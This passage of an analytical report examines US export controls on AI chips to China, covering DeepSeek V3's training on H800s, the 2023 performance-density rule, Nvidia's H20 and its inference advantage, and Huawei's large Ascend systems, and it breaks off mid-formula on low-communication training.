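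DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which overlaps communication with computation. It pairs the prediction step for one batch of text with the adjustment step for another, so that the chip calculates for one while data for the other are traveling. According to DeepSeek, within each pair the exchange of tokens between experts happened entirely during computation.

The method required each chip to hold two copies of its share of the model's parameters. It also used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, for communication during training, which made them unavailable for calculation. Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers to add separate hardware for communication.

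DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers to gain speed, but kept the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. It also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction, and returned the results at 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

Rounding to 8 bits can spoil training, because one unusually large value forces the chip to store the values that share its scale too coarsely. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each small group of numbers. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 values. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. The H100 belongs to the same generation of chips, so this work on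 precision would have been useful even without an export rule.

With these measures, Zhao and colleagues reported a utilization of 39 to 44%, depending on how they counted the operations. This is within the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers normal for large training runs. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because it measures utilization against the chip's 16-bit peak, even though much of the work ran at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. DeepSeek did not publish results for the same run on H100s, so the exact performance loss from the slower interconnect is unknown.

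### A failed threshold or a badly chosen parameter

Critics of chip thresholds can point to V3, a model close to the leading models that a Chinese developer trained on H800s. The H800 was designed to comply with the October 2022 rule, so V3 is good evidence against the rule's test, which was supposed to keep advanced training hardware out of China.

V3 is much weaker evidence against limits on computing speed, because the rule did not limit the H800's speed. If DeepSeek had been able to buy only chips with scores just under 4,800, it would have needed about 6,700 of them to train V3 in the same time at the same utilization. A well-funded company might have managed that, but V3 is not evidence that one could.

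The details of the training run suggest that BIS limited the wrong quantity. The rule left computing speed alone and restricted a connection that DeepSeek could largely do without. In October 2023, BIS removed the interconnect condition and kept the score of 4,800, now expressed as TPP, which was now enough on its own to require a license. This covered both the A800 and the H800. In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and a review of the first rule's effect on national security. BIS also added a test based on performance density.

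DeepSeek's network is some evidence that limits on chip supply matter more than slower connections. It could have linked up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They do not say which constraints, but the October 2023 rule, which ended license-free exports of the H800, is plausibly one of them.

Interconnect still matters a great deal for some work. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like V3 could answer a single user if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts. At 50 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes about 121 microseconds. Each of the model's 61 layers needs two such periods, for a total of 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's later GB200 system, which connects 72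 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, raises the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. A much stricter bandwidth limit could therefore have made inference far slower, even if it affected training less.

Such a limit would still have missed some chips. In September 2023, a month before the revision, Gupta and Reddie warned that transfer rates between chips mean little for processors like Cerebras's WSE-2, which takes up a whole silicon wafer and can keep both the calculation and its data on the chip. They recommended updating the threshold numbers every two years and reconsidering the measures every five, but BIS changed its measures after one year.

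DeepSeek's solutions required skilled engineers and a model designed around the hardware, and a less capable developer might have lost much more to the slower connection. But DeepSeek has publicly released its communication software, which reduces the work for others with the same chips.

The revision also came too late to affect the chips already in China. When it took effect on November 17, 2023, Nvidia had been free to sell the A800 for about a year and the H800 for about eight months. Buyers could keep using the chips they had, and DeepSeek was still using H800s when it published V3 in December 2024.

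## Performance density, the H20 and memory bandwidth (October 2023 to summer 2025)

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition that Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 around, and added a limit on performance density. Within a month Nvidia had samples of three chips that complied with the new rule. The most important was the H20, which has 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory.

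### The October 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) began sorting data-center chips by both TPP and performance density. The table shows what exporters had to do before shipping these chips to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
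| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | None |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | None |
| Below 1,600 | Any | None |

After receiving a notice, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a license. BIS used this middle group for less powerful chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

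Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers faced lighter rules, needing a notice at a TPP of 4,800 or more and nothing below that. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was above the threshold. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts its TPP at about 5,285 and notes that Nvidia released a compliant version for China, the RTX 4090D.

BIS wanted the density limit to stop people from buying a larger number of smaller data-center chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. It was trying to answer this aggregation objection with another measure of individual chips. Its press release also described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds."

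CSET points out that simply lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Density separates new, efficient chips from old ones. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, for example, has a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimetres. Its density of about 2.5 was too low for the rule to cover it.

The rule is confusing about interconnect. In one reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate as a parameter, but the new control text sets no limit on that rate, and BIS announced the parameter's removal in its press release.

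### What density blocks and what it lets through

If a designer divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below a TPP threshold of 4,800. But each would also have only a quarter of the H100's silicon, about 204 square millimetres, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92. To sell a chip of that speed without a license or a notice, the designer would have to bring its density below 1.6, which takes at least 2,470 square millimetres of silicon, more than three times the area of the H100's die.

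Dividing the H100 into ten chips would in theory avoid the density limit, because each would have a TPP of about 1,580, below the level at which density starts to count. The buyer would then need ten chips, each with its own memory and network connection, to match one H100. The chips would also have to sit on separate boards, because BIS adds up the TPP of chips that share a board.

A designer can also keep the die large and make it slower. CSET reports that BIS counts the entire area of each modern logic die, including the small memories built into it, but not the separate memory stacks next to it. Disabled circuits still take up area, so disabling part of a large die lowers both TPP and performance density.

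With this approach, a buyer using chips with a density just under 3.2 needs about 4,950 square millimetres of advanced silicon to match the speed of one H100, six times what the H100 uses. With chips just under 1.6, the buyer needs twelve times as much silicon as the H100 uses. In effect, the density limits set a minimum amount of silicon for each unit of computing speed, but they don't limit memory.

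### The H20, L20 and L2

On November 9, 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, described three new chips in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. They had thought the government had closed every loophole, but found Nvidia "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The figures below come from 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

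| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 4,000 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 864 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 300 |

Each chip is within 4% of a limit. If Nvidia had raised the H20's TPP to 2,400, its density limit would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.6, and every sale to China would have required a notice.

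The H20's TPP and performance density imply a die of about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's. Nvidia kept the full-size die and disabled much of it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 41% fewer cores than the top H100. The missing cores explain only part of the lost speed, so Nvidia must also have slowed AI arithmetic on each remaining core to about a quarter of the H100's rate.

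Nvidia kept or improved almost everything else. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 80 and 3,350 for the standard H100. Because BIS no longer used interconnect speed as a criterion, Nvidia could also restore NVLink to its full speed of 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800, according to Guru3D.

The H20 is similar to the V100 of 2017 in TPP and density, but its memory is more than four times as fast. The export test for finished chips did not consider memory, although BIS already treated it as a sign of an AI chip in another part of the same rule. That part requires a foundry to investigate before making a chip if the customer's design has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory next to the processor.

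Sales of the H20 started slowly. Server makers had trouble with the chip, and Nvidia postponed it to early 2024. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $12,000 to $15,000, less than the roughly $17,000 for Huawei's competing Ascend 910B. 3DTested puts 2024 sales at about one million chips. According to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, then ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models.

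### Why memory limits text generation

To generate each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory but does only one or two arithmetic operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated how many operations each chip can perform for every byte it reads from memory. The H100 can perform about 590 at 8-bit precision and the H20 about 74. When a workload needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is faster because it has more bandwidth.

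The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 70 gigabytes, so an H20 can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with 48 on an H100. The H20 is 19% faster, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Patel and colleagues reported a similar advantage for inference, of more than 20%.

A chip's total output grows with the number of users it serves at once, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. At 140 billion operations per token, the H20, which performs 296 trillion operations per second, can generate at most about 2,100 tokens per second. The H100, which performs 1,979 trillion, can generate about 14,100.

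| Users served at once | H20 (tokens per second, all users) | H100 (tokens per second, all users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 6,100 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The table leaves out the memory that each user's conversation uses. With this model loaded, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations and an H20 has 26, so one H100 could not serve 300 users unless their conversations were very short. An operator would need to spread the model over several chips to get the full benefit of the H100's speed.

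The H20 does better still with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips read most of the model but use each part for only a few tokens. Liu analyzed a cluster of 16 H20s running a model of DeepSeek-V3's size for 64 users, each with about 8,000 tokens of text. With one common way of dividing the model among the chips, reading memory takes 19.7 milliseconds per step and arithmetic takes 3.0. At the H100's speed, arithmetic would take less than half a millisecond, but the chips would still wait for memory. That division runs out of memory at about 70 users, long before arithmetic becomes the limit. Another division has room for about 644 users, and with that many, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, so the H20's slower arithmetic does limit its performance.

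These speeds are upper limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a model of about 7 billion parameters with a single user and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much cheaper Nvidia chip, reached 79%. On very fast chips, starting each small calculation takes up much of the running time. The H20's real advantage over the H100 can therefore be smaller or larger than 19%, depending on the model and the software.

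### Where the H20 falls behind

Before a model can answer, it has to process the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, using each parameter thousands of times after reading it once, so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) compares this with text generation on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Lowering the chip's clock speed slowed prompt processing, but the main calculations in text generation were limited by memory at any clock speed.

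Liu estimates that 16 H20s need at least 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 8,000 tokens with the DeepSeek-type model, while 16 H100s would need about 38. If each chip processes the prompt at half its peak speed, an H20 running the 70-billion-parameter model finishes a 500-token answer sooner than an H100 only when the prompt is shorter than about 2,100 tokens. A chatbot answering short questions stays below that length, but a programming agent reading long files exceeds it.

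Operators can reduce this weakness by processing prompts on one group of chips and generating answers on another. A Chinese company that still had H800s could use them for the prompts and H20s for the answers.

Training also depends mainly on arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days. Finishing the run in the same time with H20s, at the same utilization, would have taken about 13,700 of them. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $200,000 for a server with eight H20s and $280,000 for one with eight H800s. At those prices, the servers would have cost about $340 million instead of $72 million, nearly five times as much. The H20 might reach a somewhat higher utilization, because it calculates more slowly but exchanges data over NVLink at the H100's full speed.

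At these prices, an H20 buyer paid about 40% less per unit of memory bandwidth than an H800 buyer. The October 2023 test made hardware for training much more expensive but did not raise the cost of hardware for generating text, at least for buyers who could previously have bought an H800.

BIS wrote the 2023 test to keep China from training advanced models, and for that purpose it was much stronger than its predecessor. The best chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a license had the full arithmetic speed of an H100 under the 2022 rule, but only 15% of that speed under the 2023 rule. Memory bandwidth was a less obvious concern when developers used most of their computing power for training.

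### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

In November 2024, the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion parameters for each token. It matched or outscored open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests. Tencent wrote in the description published with the code that it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues presented this as the first public evidence that a Chinese company had trained a leading model on chips that complied with the export rules.

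They also looked in the training code for signs of the hardware. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct connection between servers that Nvidia offers only on data-center chips. These features fit the H20, but also the A100 and the H100, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot narrow the choice further from the code. The identification therefore depends on Tencent's own statement.

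Tencent also had other chips. It reported using A100s for an image model it released in May 2024. Its statement about Hunyuan-Large does not rule out that it used such chips for experiments before the main training run.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that export controls on semiconductors are "leaky proxies" for control over AI, because better software keeps changing how much capability a given amount of hardware can produce. Tencent, for example, used a mixture-of-experts design to reduce computation, did much of the arithmetic at 16 bits, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to spread the model across the memory of many chips. In their view, lowering the TPP threshold further would only repeat the cycle of restriction and adaptation. They suggest that the government instead train its own models on limited hardware to learn what a foreign developer could achieve.

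No TPP level guarantees a ceiling on capability, and the argument is correct on that point. It is weaker as an argument that the controls make no difference, because all of these techniques also work on unrestricted chips. An American developer with H100s can use the same software, and each H100 still has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of an H20.

*Whack-a-Chip* also understates this gap. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure that traces back to a 28% deficit Wccftech reported from a single synthetic test. That test evidently depended little on the arithmetic that Nvidia had cut the most. For large training runs, 15% of the H100's performance is a better guide.

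The number of active parameters allows a rough estimate of how much more chip time Tencent needed with the slower chip. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, each trillion tokens of training would take about 61,000 chip-days on H20s, compared with 9,100 on H100s. A cluster of 2,000 H20s would need about a month per trillion tokens, which is slow but manageable for a company of Tencent's size.

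Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a rich company can train a large, competitive model on H20s, so the H20 is useful for training as well as inference. We can't tell from one model how much better Tencent would have done with the same budget and unrestricted chips. Tencent did not say how long the training took, and nobody repeated the run on H100s. Hunyuan-Large matched leading open models, but matching the best closed models of the time would have required much more computing power.

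### The dispute over inference chips

By early 2025, critics of H20 sales had mostly stopped arguing that China would train models on the chip and turned to what China could do with fast inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that inference had become part of building models. Developers use existing models to write training data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts is text generation, which the H20 does best. Newer models also give better answers when they generate more text before answering.

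ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* makes a similar argument and adds that China's scattered data centers, a handicap for large training runs, are more useful for inference. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* emphasizes deployment more than new models. With enough H20s, China could serve more users and run more AI agents at once, getting more economic value from the models it already had.

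In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht defends the sales, arguing that the H20 is a chip for deploying models and that a country that can import only H20s lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. Leicht also warns that a ban on inference chips would suggest that the United States wants to hold back China's growth in general, when it had said it wanted only to keep China from developing frontier AI.

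Leicht's distinction still holds for the most arithmetic-heavy part of training, where H20s cost several times as much for the same work. Hunyuan-Large is not a counterexample, because it was not a frontier model. But the distinction becomes less useful as developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, because the same H20s can serve customers during the day and generate training attempts for the next model at night.

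The two sides also disagreed about supply. The Institute for Progress argued that every H20 takes up manufacturing capacity that Nvidia could use for better chips for American buyers. The H20's die size supports this, since it is as large as the H100's. The lost capacity is smaller if Nvidia makes some H20s from flawed dies, whose broken sections it would have to disable anyway.

### Controls on memory (December 2024 to April 2025)

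In December 2024, the United States restricted exports to China of HBM sold as a separate component, but not HBM already packaged with a processor. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could no longer freely buy HBM for their own AI chips, while Chinese buyers could still import an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it. The Institute for Progress reports that the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile about a year's supply.

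The institute proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-center AI chip packaged with controlled memory, which would let it reuse its existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density, and adjust that measure as technology changed.

The institute published its case on April 15, 2025. By then, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The institute argued that these sales were probably already illegal, because the rules had barred exports of such chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. By its calculation, a data center could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the buyers would have had to spread their order over about 500 data centers to comply.

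On the same day, Nvidia told investors that officials had informed it on April 9 that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." Officials said buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. On April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The new controls also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI308 (Fortune, 2025).

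The government had now brought back interconnect, which BIS had dropped 18 months earlier, and made memory bandwidth a criterion for a finished chip for the first time. It notified companies directly instead of revising the published thresholds, which was fast but left the new limit vague. The wording clearly covers a chip with memory as fast as the H20's, but it is less clear what "combination" means for a chip slightly slower on both measures. The government had also set the limit at the level of an existing product, as it had with the A100 in 2022, so designers again knew what they had to stay below.

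Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter. Nvidia had been taking orders for the chip since February 2024, according to Wccftech, so a large stock was already in China when the government acted about 14 months later.

### The reversal of summer 2025

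The government kept the license requirement but soon began to apply it differently. In July 2025 the Trump administration signaled that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade war truce (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that officials had begun reviewing license applications in late July (AlphaStreet).

In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. On an H20 priced at $12,000 to $15,000, that is about $1,800 to $2,250. Even if Nvidia passed on the whole cost, raising the price by about 18%, memory bandwidth would still cost less per unit than on an H800 at the earlier prices. The payment did not reduce what a buyer could do with the chip.

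Nvidia wrote in the filing quoted by Capital Brief that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The government had granted licenses for some customers in August, but Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under them. Kress estimated that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased.

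Twenty national security experts, including former officials of the Bush and first Trump administrations, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to restore the ban. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rejected this view. Expecting strong demand, Nvidia ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC.

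The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in the second half of the year, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. By then, the United States had approved exports only in limited quantities. The H20's performance had not changed since 2023, but whether a Chinese company could buy one now depended on US and Chinese government decisions about individual sales.

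## Building large systems from weaker chips (2023 to 2026)

A buyer who cannot get the fastest chips can connect a larger number of slower ones, but the larger system costs more to build and power, breaks down more often and spends more time moving data. How much these drawbacks matter depends mainly on how slow the chips are.

### Matching 10,000 H100s

Suppose a developer wants the training capacity of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization but can get only Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 910C has a peak of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 989 trillion. At equal utilization, the developer would need about 12,700 910Cs. A larger system would probably run less efficiently, and at 30% utilization the developer would need about 16,900. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that a 910C does 60% of an H100's work, which gives a similar total of about 16,700.

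Huawei sells the 910C in a 384-chip system, the CloudMatrix 384. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts its power use at about 560 kilowatts, or almost 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the network. For Nvidia's chips, the figure is roughly 1.3 kilowatts at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the data center's power as 350 megawatts, and McGuire estimates that it holds the equivalent of 275,000 H200s, which use about as much power as H100s.

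| System | Chips | Eight-chip servers | Utilization | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 40% | 13 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,700 | 1,590 | 40% | 19 |
| Ascend 910C, less efficient | 16,900 | 2,110 | 30% | 25 |
| H20 | 66,800 | 8,350 | 40% | 42 |

The last row assumes that an H20 uses half the power of an H100. The Colossus figure probably includes cooling and the 560-kilowatt figure probably does not, so the real difference between the H100 and the 910C may be larger.

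The less efficient 910C system needs about 12 megawatts more than the H100 cluster. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $8 million a year. Servers with 10,000 H800s would have cost about $350 million, at $280,000 per server. The extra electricity therefore costs only about 2% of the hardware price each year, as long as the grid can supply it.

Hardware is a much bigger expense for a buyer limited to H20s. At $200,000 per server, the 66,800 chips would cost about $1.7 billion. The 910C avoids this extra expense because its TPP is about 12,500, well above the US limit of 4,800. Huawei's ability to sell it in China does not depend on a US export license.

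### Network equipment, delays and failures

Every additional chip needs a network connection, and the connections need switches. The time chips lose to communication depends on how the developer divides the work. In data parallelism, using the method Epoch AI describes, each group of chips sends roughly as much data as the model contains, no matter how many groups take part. Replacing one fast group with four slow ones therefore produces about four times the total traffic, but the exchange need not take much longer if each group has an equally fast connection. A developer can avoid much of the delay by buying more network equipment.

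This works less well when the developer has to split the model itself among more chips, because those chips then exchange partial results so often that even short delays add up.

A larger cluster also fails more often. If chips fail independently and any failure stops the run, then:

average time between failures of the cluster = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, or once for every 5.6 years of chip time. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would run for about five hours between interruptions, one of 16,900 for three hours and one of 66,800 for 45 minutes. If each interruption wastes 15 minutes, the three clusters would lose about 5%, 8% and 25% of their time.

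Developers can reduce these losses by letting the working machines continue when others fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year, a much higher rate than Meta's. With 150,000 chips, an ordinary training run spent 72% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for a run that could continue on the remaining machines. Dividing the cluster into eight loosely connected groups raised the figure to 98%. With 2.4 million chips, the same three arrangements achieved 18%, 40% and 80%. Failures are therefore a serious drawback of using many weak chips, but better software can recover much of the lost time.

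### How far one training run can be divided

During training, the chips process a batch of text, adjust the model, and start the next batch with the adjusted version. A developer can use more chips by enlarging the batch, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding text to each batch improves the model very little.

DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for V3. A batch of that size holds about 15,000 texts of 4,096 tokens, so at most 15,000 groups of chips can each work on a whole text. To use more chips, the developer must put several in each group and split the model or the text among them, which requires fast connections between the chips.

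Larger training runs are easier to divide among chips, because the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, 135 times as many as V3 was trained on.

A training run also has a minimum duration, however many chips the developer has, because each step must wait for the previous one and signals take time to cross the network. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data begins to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations and that delays rule out runs above 2 × 10³¹ unless developers can use much larger batches. The lower figure is about 40 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run when the model was released in July 2025. Weaker chips in a larger network could reach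 these limits with less compute, but a developer trying to match 10,000 H100s is far below them.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The best-documented attempt to make up for slower chips with more of them is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Twelve racks hold 32 Ascend 910C AI chips each, and another four hold only network switches. Each eight-chip server has seven switch chips, and the switch racks contain 112 more, so the system has more switch chips (448) than AI chips (384).

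This equipment lets any chip communicate with any other at nearly full speed. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server, and that the longer path adds less than a microsecond of delay. DeepSeek's H800 cluster had a much slower network between servers, so the company had to design V3 around that limit.

Huawei used optical links because electrical signals in copper wires weaken over the distances between racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the system uses 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 for each AI chip, to convert between electrical signals and light. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept these drawbacks because it could not make a faster chip.

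Nvidia's comparable product is the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips in a single rack. The table uses figures from Patel and colleagues, heise online and The Day After AI's *Huawei CloudMatrix 384 vs Nvidia GB200 NVL72*.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory attached to the AI chips (terabytes) | 49 | 14 |
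| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | 124 to 137 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The lower power figure for Nvidia is an earlier estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The higher figure follows from the firm's later calculation that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 system to get 1.7 times the speed. It consumes about 2.5 times as much energy per 16-bit operation, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a ratio of 2.3. A buyer who can get Nvidia's systems could install two, which would together provide 360 petaflops and use less than half the power of one CloudMatrix.

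The comparison is worse for Huawei at low precision. The 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic, while heise online quotes 1,440 petaflops at 4 bits for the Nvidia system. That number probably assumes sparsity, since halving the precision twice would only raise 180 petaflops to 720. Even 720 is well ahead of anything the 910Cs can do. Huawei's advantage is the size of its system, because a model too large for 72 chips can run on 384 without using a slower outside network.

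### Later Huawei systems and their use

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. The company exhibited a 1,024-chip version in 2026, with 64 chips in each of 16 cabinets. 陶 gives its speed as 1 exaflop (1,000 petaflops) at 8 bits. If that figure refers to the 1,024-chip version, each chip performs about 1 petaflop and has a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the 910C. McGuire had noticed the same decline in Huawei's published plans and took it as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make fast chips. Huawei responded to the decline with a larger and faster network. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the delay at each network connection fell from 2 microseconds to 0.2.

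In September 2026 Huawei presented a system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and 8 exaflops of 8-bit compute, or about 2 petaflops per chip. That would give the 960 roughly the same TPP as the H100. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), one version, the 960DT, will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second, almost three times the H100's bandwidth.

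TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that about 5,500 new optical units, mounted close to the processors, replace 40,000 separate transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is roughly the power consumption of an entire CloudMatrix. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, whereas McGuire, writing in December 2025, had expected the 960 only at the end of 2027. Li's *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the system for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. No customer had trained one on it, because the chip was not yet on sale.

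TechNode reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 of the older 910C systems by September 2026. If each system has 384 chips, 1,000 systems contain 384,000 chips. At 60% of an H100's performance per chip, they are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. The combined computing power of all these installations is less than McGuire's estimate for Colossus alone.

Huawei's cloud division sells access to AI models that run on the CloudMatrix (*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, 2025). It scheduled a similar service on the Ascend 950 for September 30, 2026 in China and November 30 in the rest of the world (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026). In November, a roughly $150 million cluster of Ascend 950DTs began operating in southern China for foreign customers (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный»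 ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026).

The evidence about training is more limited. 陶 says the 384-chip system can train leading models without foreign hardware, but doesn't name the models or say how long the training took. Huawei has published much more detail about running DeepSeek's R1 model on these systems than about training models on them.

### Training across several sites

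The chips can be in separate locations. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger hypothetical network of 23 data centers, with a combined power of 10 gigawatts and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber connecting them. The sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange adjustments to it after each batch. Each batch takes about 5 seconds and each exchange about 0.22 seconds, so training takes less than 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A developer with enough money can therefore combine several smaller data centers into one training system, which matters for any rule that limits each site separately.

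That plan needs a dedicated network with very high capacity. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if adjustments were exchanged after every batch over a home internet connection that uploads 60 million bits per second.

Low-communication training avoids most of these exchanges. Google DeepMind researchers published its best-known form, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. The groups then compare their copies with the version they all started from and calculate the average difference:

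D = average over all groups of (shared parameters at the start − group's parameters after training)

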